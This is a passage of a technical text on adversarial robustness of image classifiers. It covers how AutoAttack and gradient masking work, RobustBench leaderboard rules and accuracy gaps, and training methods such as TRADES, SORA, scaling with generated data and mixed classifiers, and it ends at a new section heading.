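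The second attack is APGD with a different loss. A classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities p. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y, and its gradient is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + the sum of pᵢ∇zᵢ over the other classes.

When the model is extremely confident, p_y is almost 1 and the gradient nearly vanishes. For example, if a three-class model gives the correct class a score of 300 and the other two 100 and −100, the class scoring 100 has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. This is too small for the usual 32-bit format, so the computer rounds it to zero. Every term of the gradient is then exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by 100 gives 3, 1 and −1. This leaves the model's answers unchanged but lowers the probability of the correct class to 87%, which makes the gradient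 usable.

Croce and Hein's replacement, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

DLR = −(z_y − the highest other score) / (the highest score − the third-highest score).

In the example, the loss is −0.5 both before the division (−200/400) and after it (−2/4). AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, and tries nine wrong classes in turn.

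The third attack, FAB (fast adaptive boundary), looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again for nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. On one CIFAR-10 network, the separate attacks left robust accuracies of 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, but together they left 29.35% because they succeeded on partly different images. Another network, whose developers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%, kept 89.48% under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under the targeted DLR version.

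Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 defended models that involve no randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported for 48 of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since attacks designed for a particular model may be stronger.

### Signs that an attack has failed

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients give an attack little or no guidance even though the model is still easy to fool. In Croce and Hein's tests, one network's accuracy fell only from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy. Its gradients were zero for nearly every input value. The full AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

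A tester can detect many such cases by comparing attacks. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack has failed. *Keep It Real* (2025) examined defences that pass each image through a learned compressor before classifying it. One compressor did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks that used substitute gradients. With another compressor, the attack that used the true gradients was the strongest or nearly the strongest, which suggests that the defence was not merely hiding them.

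A second check is to measure robust accuracy at several budgets. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for paper ballots, found that accuracy measured with APGD rose with the budget on one network. The paper traced the masking in its models to rounding, since many of their predictions had a confidence of exactly 0 or 1.

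At very large L-infinity budgets, robust accuracy has an exact upper limit. If the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, the classifier must give them all the same label. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common in its test set, so robust accuracy can be at most 10%. If a test at such a budget finds 30%, the attack is broken, and its results at small budgets are suspect too.

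An attack may also stop too early. The measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, for example, fell another four points when they increased the attack from 7 PGD steps to 20. Testers should add steps and restarts until robust accuracy stops falling, and they should keep the most damaging input change found at any step. Many attack libraries return only the change from the last step, according to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025). The paper presents AttackBench, a benchmark that compares attacks given the same number of passes through the network.

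These checks can expose a bad evaluation, but a model that passes them may still be less robust than it looks. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that even TRADES, an established training method, produces gradient masking under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the setting that balances accuracy against robustness.

### The rules of RobustBench

Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack as the standard test on their leaderboard and exclude three kinds of model on which it is unreliable. A model must in general have non-zero gradients, which rules out defences that round their inputs. It must also always give the same answer to the same input, and it may not run an optimisation loop for each prediction, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or requires a lot of computation.

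Randomised classifiers show why the rules are needed. Croce and Hein attacked them by averaging 20 gradients at every step so that the noise would partly cancel out. Under this attack, one classifier's robust accuracy was 26.3%, compared with a published 52.8%. Averaging doesn't always work, and robust accuracy needs a separate definition for models whose answers vary from run to run.

Developers who want a permanent leaderboard entry must publish a paper and share the trained network with the operators, who run AutoAttack themselves. AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result. Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing a network with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered the figure to 7.40%.

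The test is slow. An image that withstands every attack takes 1,900 gradient-based steps and 5,000 further queries, and testing one medium-sized CIFAR-10 network took 11.8 hours on a single data-centre GPU. That network's robust accuracy was 62.82%, and it hardly changed when the test was repeated with four random seeds (the standard deviation was 0.016 percentage points). The number of test images affects the uncertainty much more. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the standard error from sampling is about 0.5 points. Some researchers save time by attacking fewer images, as in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which used 1,024. The standard error can then reach 1.6 points, which is more than the difference between many neighbouring entries on the leaderboard.

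### A two-point gain that disappeared

A model can satisfy the rules and still score too high. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took robust networks trained by others and added an operation that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. On CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, this raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

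The operation's gradient is zero wherever it flattens a value. Amini and colleagues add the operation after training because zero gradients would obstruct training, but they obstruct a gradient-based attack in the same way. They also chose the width of the band of values to flatten by searching for the highest measured robustness, and such a search can favour a width that blocks the attack without making the model more robust.

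An adaptive attack can get around the problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real operation when computing the model's output, but replaces it with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard lists the MeanSparse network's accuracy as 42.25% under APGD with BPDA. The best known figure for the same network without MeanSparse is 42.66%, so an apparent gain of 2.1 points becomes a loss of 0.4, which is small enough to be sampling error.

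The 75.28% that Bunzel lists for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is also a MeanSparse result under AutoAttack. The model list that Croce and colleagues publish with their software puts that network at 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the network it was built from. RobustBench shows the AutoAttack result and the best-known result in separate columns, and a designer should use the lower of the two.

### The accuracy gap in 186 models

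RobustBench ranks defended models against each other. To measure how much accuracy these models lose on ordinary inputs, Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 of them with that of three undefended references. Two are the best and median ordinary models from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. The third, the matched architecture, is an ordinary network of the same or a related design. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points.

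| Leaderboard | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 |
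| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 |

The accuracy lost by making a model robust depends heavily on the task. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have images of the same size and use the same perturbation limit under L-infinity, but robust models lose more than twice as much accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10.

These averages include old and weak models. The ten most robust models on each leaderboard trail the best ordinary model by 5.85 points on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 5.70 on CIFAR-10 under L2, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet. The gap has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the average robust model published in 2019 was 25 points behind the best ordinary model of its day, compared with 13.7 points for those published in 2024. On CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, the gap fell from 12.4 to 8.1 points over the same period.

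### Choosing the reference model

The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best ordinary model reflects differences in network design and training data as well as the effect of the defence. Bunzel tried to remove the effect of extra data by excluding entries that the site marks as using it, but the best accuracy stayed the same on every leaderboard. The marking is unreliable, because the best ImageNet model, CoCa, remained after the exclusion even though its developers trained it on billions of images from outside ImageNet. The median is not a neutral standard either, because it depends on which results people submit. The ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy, and some of the lowest come from models given only a few examples of each class.

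Comparing models with the same architecture comes closer to isolating the defence's effect, but an exact match often doesn't exist. For 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, the match is only a proxy, a related architecture with a published accuracy. Across the 90 exact matches alone, the average gap is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, 4.04 under L2 and 13.96 on CIFAR-100, and it remains 8.52 on ImageNet. The large change on CIFAR-100 may be weak evidence about the quality of the proxies, since only 10 of its 38 models have exact matches and those 10 may differ from the rest in other ways.

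One robust CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-70-16 with a clean accuracy of 93.25%, shows how much the measured loss of accuracy depends on the reference. The network has 70 layers and a width multiplier of 16. Computation grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width.

| Undefended reference | Clean accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary model | 99.50% | 6.25 |
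| Median ordinary model | 98.90% | 5.65 |
| WideResNet-28-10, published accuracy | 96.00% | 2.75 |
| WideResNet-40-8, Bunzel's proxy | 95.34% | 2.09 |
| WideResNet-28-10, as listed by RobustBench | 94.78% | 1.53 |

On 10,000 ordinary images, the robust network makes 675 errors, the best ordinary model makes 50, and the proxy makes 466. The robust network therefore makes 13.5 times as many errors as the best ordinary model and about 1.4 times as many as the proxy.

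The proxy probably makes the gap look too small. It is far smaller than the robust network, a WideResNet-70-16, and needs only about a seventh of the computation. It is also 1.22 points less accurate than the published WideResNet-28-10, which has the same architecture as the proxy but was presumably trained differently. Training data can also distort the comparison. The developers of the robust network added artificially generated images (50 million for its CIFAR-100 counterpart), and nobody knows how much an ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would gain from them.

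One wrong baseline accuracy can reverse the result. In an earlier version of Bunzel's comparison, one robust ResNet-18 was 21.08 percentage points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, until he corrected the counterpart's accuracy to 93.02%.

The right reference model depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company choosing what to deploy should compare the robust model with the best ordinary model it could run with its data, hardware and time. The 6.25-point gap is relevant only if the company could run the 99.50% model. A researcher measuring how much adversarial training reduces accuracy needs an ordinary network with the same architecture, data and training schedule. Training that network usually takes much less computation than training the robust one, so a developer who has built a robust model can normally train the reference too.

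### A reporting checklist

Neither RobustBench nor VanillaBench lists latency or computation, so a model can rank higher simply by being larger. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the software's list, a WideResNet-94-16, has 73.71% robust accuracy, and the best WideResNet-28-10 has 67.73%. The larger model is six points more robust but needs roughly nine times the computation per prediction. Another entry reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy by mixing the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier, which requires running two large networks on every image.

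A report on a defended model should therefore include:

1. The threat model, including the norm and the budget.
2. The clean accuracy of the defended model and of an undefended reference, with the architecture, training data and training schedule of both. If the reference is a proxy, name the architecture it stands in for.
3. The robust accuracy under AutoAttack and under the strongest adaptive attack tried, with the lower figure as the headline.
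4. The settings of the adaptive attack, including its loss, steps, restarts and any substitute gradients, and the number of test images.
5. Robust accuracy at several budgets, up to one large enough to defeat any classifier, and a comparison of black-box with white-box attacks.
6. The computation used for training, for both the defended model and the reference.
7. The computation per prediction for both models, counting every network and every repeated run.
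8. The delay per prediction for both models on the same named hardware, with the number of inputs processed at once. Give the slowest 1% of predictions as well as the median, because a defence that does extra work only on suspicious inputs can have a good median and still keep some users waiting.

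## Training a robust classifier and tuning the balance

All 186 defended models in Bunzel's comparison were adversarially trained. A designer who uses adversarial training still has to choose how strong to make the training attacks, how to weigh clean accuracy against robust accuracy, and how much data and computation to use. Some of these choices move the Pareto front outward, so that the new network beats earlier ones on one measure without losing on the others, while the rest only move the network to a different point on the existing front.

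### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each example with the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here f_θ(x + δ) is the network's output after the attacker adds the perturbation δ to the image x. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD. With a budget of 8 levels and ten PGD steps of 2 levels, common settings for CIFAR-10, one training step goes like this:

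1. Take a batch of labelled images and attack each one with PGD, keeping the weights fixed. Ten steps of 2 levels can carry a pixel value across the whole allowed range, which is 16 levels wide.
2. Run the network on the attacked images, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
3. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient, then throw the attacked images away.

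Training has to generate new attacked images after every update because each update changes which perturbations the network is vulnerable to. A network trained on a fixed set of attacked images could learn to resist only those.

An ordinary training step takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The procedure above takes eleven of each, ten for the attack and one for the update. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) likewise say in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

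Counting passes slightly overstates the computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts a training step with a ten-step attack as nine times the computation of an ordinary one. A rough calculation gives the same figure. If a forward pass, the backward pass to the pixels and the gradients for the weights each take one unit, an ordinary step takes three units, and an attack step takes two because it needs no weight gradients. Ten attack steps and one update then take 23 units, or 7.7 times the ordinary step. The paper's training method also runs the network on the clean images, which adds about four units and brings the ratio to nine.

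Whichever count is right, the developer pays it once. The finished network has the same size and speed as an ordinary one.

### Single-step training and its sudden collapse

Attacking with fewer steps saves computation. With the one-step fast gradient sign method, a training step takes two forward-backward passes instead of eleven. But this can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe accuracy under PGD falling to nearly zero, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training set), while accuracy under the one-step attack rises and can exceed clean accuracy.

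Their explanation starts from the fixed size of the training attack. If every attacked image lies one full step away from the original, the network can lower its training loss by becoming correct at exactly that distance, even if it is wrong at the untested points in between. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with one-step attacks of many sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255, because the larger step jumped over the region where the network was wrong.

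This gives a developer several warning signs to look for:

- PGD accuracy on a small held-out set drops while one-step accuracy holds or rises.
- Accuracy under the one-step attack is higher than clean accuracy.
- Accuracy under the one-step attack goes up as the perturbation gets larger.

The first check is reliable but takes extra computation, and the collapse may come between two checks. Once it has happened, most single-step methods can't recover. Teymourian and colleagues therefore propose a measure called PertAlign, the cosine similarity between two gradients of the loss with respect to the pixels, one taken where the attack step starts and the other where it ends. The cosine is near 1 when the loss is nearly linear between the two points, and it falls as the loss surface bends. Training already computes the first gradient to make the attack and nearly all of the second to update the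 weights, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one CIFAR-10 run, it began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the one-step and PGD accuracies visibly separated.

SORA (second-order adaptive training) uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. Let g be the gradient at the start, p its signs and g′ the gradient at the end. In the direction of the step, the loss initially rises at a rate of ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. At the end of the step the rate is p·g′. Call the ratio of the two v. If the slope falls steadily from 1 to v (in relative terms) over a step of length α, it reaches zero at

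α / (1 − v),

and a longer step would go past the peak. SORA uses this formula with a constant of 0.02 in place of α, and never goes beyond twice the budget. With v = 0.5, the step is 0.04, or about 10 brightness levels. With v = 0.75, the formula gives about 20 levels and the cap reduces it to 16. SORA then draws a separate step for each pixel value between zero and this maximum, so the network can't adapt to one fixed distance. The ratio comes from a running average over earlier batches, which saves a further pass.

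Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with other single-step methods on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Among those methods, N-FGSM adds stronger random noise before the step, and AAER penalises attacked images whose loss is lower than that of the originals. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and robust accuracy was measured under AutoAttack.

| Single-step method | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST robust | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 robust |
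|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

SORA has better clean and robust accuracy for about the same amount of training compute, so it gives developers a better trade-off when they don't have enough compute for multi-step training. Teymourian and colleagues still treat ten-step training as the upper bound for accuracy.

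The comparison used one fixed configuration per method, which can be unfair to methods that need tuning. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings on PathMNIST but found none for the rival methods that worked there without a large loss on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. SORA's adaptive step seems to matter mostly on hard data. On CIFAR-10, SORA stayed at its largest step for almost all of training. On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23% but raised clean accuracy from 84.69% to 89.93%.

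### TRADES

Plain adversarial training has no explicit setting for the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues supplied one with TRADES, which they derived by splitting the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of unattacked inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. An attack succeeds on an input in exactly these two cases, so

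robust error = natural error + boundary error.

A model that classifies 930 of 1,000 images correctly and keeps 750 of them correct under attack has a natural error of 7%, a boundary error of 18% and a robust error of 25%. (The equation assumes that the attack is the strongest possible one.)

Neither error is something that gradient descent can minimise, because a count of mistakes jumps instead of changing smoothly. Zhang and colleagues replaced both with smooth losses and proved that, for two classes, the result bounds how far the robust error can exceed the best achievable natural error. The training objective is

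min over θ of the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where x′ is any image within the budget around x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second, D, measures how far apart the network's class probabilities are for the clean and attacked images, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance.

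The attack inside TRADES searches for a perturbed image whose output differs as much as possible from the clean image's output, whatever the correct label is. It starts from a tiny random displacement because at the clean image the two outputs are identical and the gradient of their difference is zero.

A two-class example shows the effect of the weight β. Suppose network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the clean image and 0.60 on the attacked one, while network B gives it 0.75 and 0.60. Both networks classify both images correctly. The first term is 0.105 for A and 0.288 for B, and the second is 0.226 for A and 0.050 for B. With β = 1, the totals are 0.332 and 0.338, which slightly favours A. With β = 6, they are 1.463 and 0.587, which strongly favours B. A large weight favours a network whose output changes less under attack, even if it is less confident on clean images.

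Very small and very large values of the weight β produce quite different classifiers. Zhang and colleagues describe points on a line whose label alternates from one stretch of length ε to the next. A classifier that matches every label has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an allowed perturbation can push any point across a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50% each. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as β goes to zero and towards the second as β grows without limit.

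In the original TRADES experiments of 2019, a WideResNet-34-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with β = 1 had a clean accuracy of 88.64% and a robust accuracy of 49.14% under 20-step PGD. With β = 6, the figures were 84.92% and 56.61%. The earlier network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.30% and a robust accuracy of 47.04% under the same attack, so TRADES with β = 1 improved on both. The best CIFAR-10 networks now exceed these clean and robust accuracies by a wide margin.

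Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight on a smaller network, a ResNet-18. The last column below is calculated from their results.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) | Robust points gained per clean point lost, from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | – |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 4.4 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 2.0 |
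| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 0.5 |

Raising the weight β makes the network more robust but less accurate on ordinary inputs, and each additional point of robustness loses more accuracy than the last. The best row depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. If an ordinary error and a successful attack do equal harm, raising β from 1 to 2 reduces total harm only when more than about a third of all inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 5%.

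It is less clear whether TRADES moves the front when plain adversarial training is well tuned. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, cite earlier work showing that plain adversarial training can reach a comparable balance with a change to the training budget. When Wang and colleagues tested both methods on a ResNet-18, TRADES had 0.9 points more robust accuracy under AutoAttack than plain adversarial training, but 3.3 points less clean accuracy. This is a different point on the front and, judging by the table above, it gives up rather a lot of clean accuracy for the robustness gained.

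### Unlabelled and generated images

Extra data has done much more to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlabelled images can directly improve the second term of TRADES, because that term contains no label. Raghunathan and colleagues use a similar idea in self-training, where an ordinary model labels the extra images.

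Real unlabelled photographs that resemble the training set are limited in number, so developers turned to image generators. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but recent robust networks have used up to 50 million generated ones, and the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million. The extra images appear to improve robustness substantially. Wang and colleagues used their 2026 method to train a WideResNet-28-10 without extra data, and it has a robust accuracy of 51.76% under AutoAttack. The best network of that architecture in RobustBench's software list has 67.73%. Other differences in training contribute to the 16-point gap, but no change to the loss function alone has produced a gain of similar size.

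Generated data takes computation to produce and to train on, but it adds none at prediction time. For a network of fixed size, it therefore improves the best achievable trade-off between clean accuracy, robust accuracy and computation per prediction.

### How far scaling can go

Larger networks also help, but they need more computation for every prediction. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, note that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% in six years. They fitted scaling laws, formulas that predict a network's performance from its size, data and training computation, and found that more computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

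Bartoldson and colleagues carried out a larger study that also measured the quality of the generated images. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million images, from generators of seven different qualities. Their quality measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and their generators ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. They fitted the loss under attack with

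loss = A/Nᵃ + B′/Dᵇ + E′,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The remainder, E′, is the loss that would be left with an infinitely large network and unlimited images. Both B′ and E′ depend on the FID. For example, E′ = E × (1 + FID)ᵉ, so poor images leave a higher loss however many of them there are.

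The fits indicate how to divide training computation between network size and number of images. With the worst generator, the best use of ten times the computation was a network about 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With a good generator, it was a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. The share for images is larger with a good generator because poor images soon stop helping.

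Bartoldson and colleagues followed these proportions and matched the robustness of the previous best method with 20% less training computation. With the same training computation, they gained a percentage point of robust accuracy using a network a third of the size. Both results improve the available trade-offs without extra training computation, and the smaller network also needs less computation per prediction. Their largest network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous best, but took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

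The same formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times the 10²¹ scale of Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run. They estimate that this would take 25,000 data-centre GPUs 3,000 years.

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked people to classify attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated from the answers that people would also score about 90% on the full attacked test set. In roughly one image in ten, the perturbation had changed what the picture seemed to show, so that a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse. This undermines the assumption that changes of 8/255 never alter the correct label. The assumption may hold for attacks on ordinary networks but fail for attacks on robust ones. They cite earlier work in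 which images made by attacking a robust network fooled people more easily, perhaps because such a network relies more on the features that people use.

The 90% ceiling may not be firm, because the forecast stretches a formula across nine orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and the human study was small. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one training method, and Bartoldson and colleagues expect better algorithms and architectures to achieve more than scaling. The human result doesn't prove that a classifier can't exceed 90% either. RobustBench scores a network against the original label, and a network could in principle keep giving that label when people no longer would, since CIFAR-10 images of different classes are many times further apart than the perturbation budget. But the last ten points are probably not worth pursuing, because a classifier that calls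 an image a horse when people see something else does little more than satisfy the benchmark's rule.

Designers can still gain a few points of robustness on CIFAR-10 by scaling up training, but they cannot close the rest of the gap through scale alone.

### Changing a trained network

Some methods try to improve the balance between accuracy and robustness in a trained network without another round of adversarial training. One of them, MeanSparse (Amini et al.), flattens the network's internal values, which should remove some of the many tiny effects that an attacker relies on adding up. But its apparent gains disappeared under stronger attacks, so it doesn't seem to improve on the best existing trade-offs.

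Mixed classifiers have held up better. They combine an accurate ordinary network g with a robust network h by averaging their class probabilities:

probability of class i = (1 − α) · gᵢ(x) + α · hᵢ(x).

The mixture is the ordinary network at α = 0 and the robust one at α = 1. Values in between can do better than an even exchange of clean for robust accuracy if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images.

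Suppose α = 0.6 and the input is a clean picture of a cat. The ordinary network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, while the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 0.60 and "cat" 0.40. The mixture gives "cat" 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.64, so the ordinary network corrects the robust network's mistake. Now suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the ordinary network gives "cat" only 0.01, while the robust network gives it 0.90. The mixture gives "cat" 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 and remains correct.

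There is a simple condition for this to work. In the worst case, the attacker makes the ordinary network certain of a wrong class, which counts 1 − α against the right answer. If the robust network prefers the right class to every other class by a margin of at least m, it contributes at least αm in favour. The mixture therefore stays correct whenever

m > (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.6, the required margin is 0.67. No margin is large enough if α is 0.5 or less, so the robust network must have more than half the weight. The margin must also hold under an attack on both networks at once, since an attacker who knows the system will attack the mixture.

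Bai and colleagues developed two versions of this idea. In adaptive smoothing, an additional small network sets α for each input, giving the robust network more weight when the input appears to be under attack. An adaptive attacker can try to fool this additional network too. MixedNUTS instead applies a nonlinear function to the robust network's scores before mixing, which widens the margins that are already large. Only a few settings need tuning, and neither of the main networks needs retraining.

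RobustBench lists a MixedNUTS model with 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy is 1.9 points higher, and its robust accuracy about one point lower, than that of the robust WideResNet-70-16 with 93.25% clean accuracy. Among the 98 models that Bunzel compared on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, a mixed classifier from Bai and colleagues also has the smallest gap to the best ordinary model, at 4.27 points.

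Mixing therefore moves the front if we measure only the two accuracies. However, every prediction has to run both networks, which doubles the computation if they are equally large, and adaptive smoothing adds a third network. If we also measure computation per prediction, a mixture should be compared with a single robust network of twice the size. An operator who already runs a robust network and has computation to spare can add an accurate one fairly easily, and can change α later without training anything.

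### New training methods in 2026

*Robust Alignment*, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses the usual data and network sizes. It combines the reduced perturbation for images near the decision boundary with an extra training term. For this term, the developer makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks each one. The network is then trained so that its output for a blend of the two attacked copies matches the blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies. This encourages outputs that change gradually between nearby images.

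On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.92% under plain adversarial training to 83.69%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.74% to 47.94%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 2.0 points and robust accuracy by 0.6. The trade-off therefore improved, but only slightly. Cons-AT, an earlier method that also compares altered copies, came within 0.3 points of the new method on both measures on CIFAR-10, about the variation between training runs. With the larger WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, Cons-AT's clean accuracy was almost a point higher and its robust accuracy nearly the same. Attacking two copies of every image should also make each training step require considerably more computation.

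A network trained for one budget does poorly at others, so Hou and Liu designed a threat-conditional network that takes the expected budget as a second input. A small added network converts this budget into a scale and a shift for each channel of the internal values, and training covers budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. The addition increases the number of weights by 4.6% and the computation per prediction by less than 0.1%. The table compares the threat-conditional network with separately trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, using 20-step PGD at 8/255 for the robust accuracies.

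| Budget setting | One network, clean | One network, robust | Separate network, clean | Separate network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% | 95.09% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 92.86% | 22.16% | 93.09% | 20.50% |
| 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% | 84.07% | 43.10% |

At the strongest setting, the single network is better on both measures, so it improves the trade-off there. Hou and Liu also report 93.85% clean accuracy together with 45.16% robust accuracy, but only by telling the network in advance how strong each attack will be, which no operator knows. A network set to 0 is right 11.68% of the time under an attack of 8/255. The setting is still useful because an operator can adjust it during a suspected attack without storing or training several networks.

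The gain did not extend to Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With a WideResNet-28-10, the method had a robust accuracy of 21.82%, compared with 39.61% for a network trained for that budget alone.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) aims to reduce the memory that adversarial training needs. The paper starts with a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) pretrained on ImageNet. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, 5% of the network's weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient. The method uses one epoch to find the weights with the largest gradients under attack, then trains only those.

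Training only 3.6% of the ViT-B model's weights gave 82.55% clean accuracy and 41.61% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.04% and 41.16% when all the weights were trained. Sparse training therefore lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy, and its 0.45-point gain in robust accuracy is too small to mean much. On two other transformers it was worse on both measures, by up to 5.0 points clean and 2.7 points robust. It did not improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on any of the three models.

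The sparse method does better against LoRA, the usual low-memory alternative, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. On ViT-B, LoRA trained more weights and reached 79.51% clean and 38.63% robust accuracy. Peak memory was 5.6 GiB for the sparse method, 6.1 for LoRA and 6.6 for full training. The sparse method is therefore a better option than LoRA for developers who lack the memory for full adversarial training. It saves almost no time, at 1.11 seconds per training step compared with 1.12 for full training, because it still calculates every gradient before discarding most of them.

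Wang, Ding and Wang interpret the selected weights as specific to robustness, but their evidence is mixed. Setting the top 5% to zero in a fully trained network cut accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while removing a random 5% left it at 39.48%. But the same removal cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so these weights also matter for ordinary image recognition. Another test supports their interpretation better. When they selected 5% of the weights by gradients on clean images instead and trained only those, the network reached 54.33% clean and 25.36% robust accuracy, far below the result of selecting weights under attack.

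## Adding guarantees and run-time defences within a delay budget

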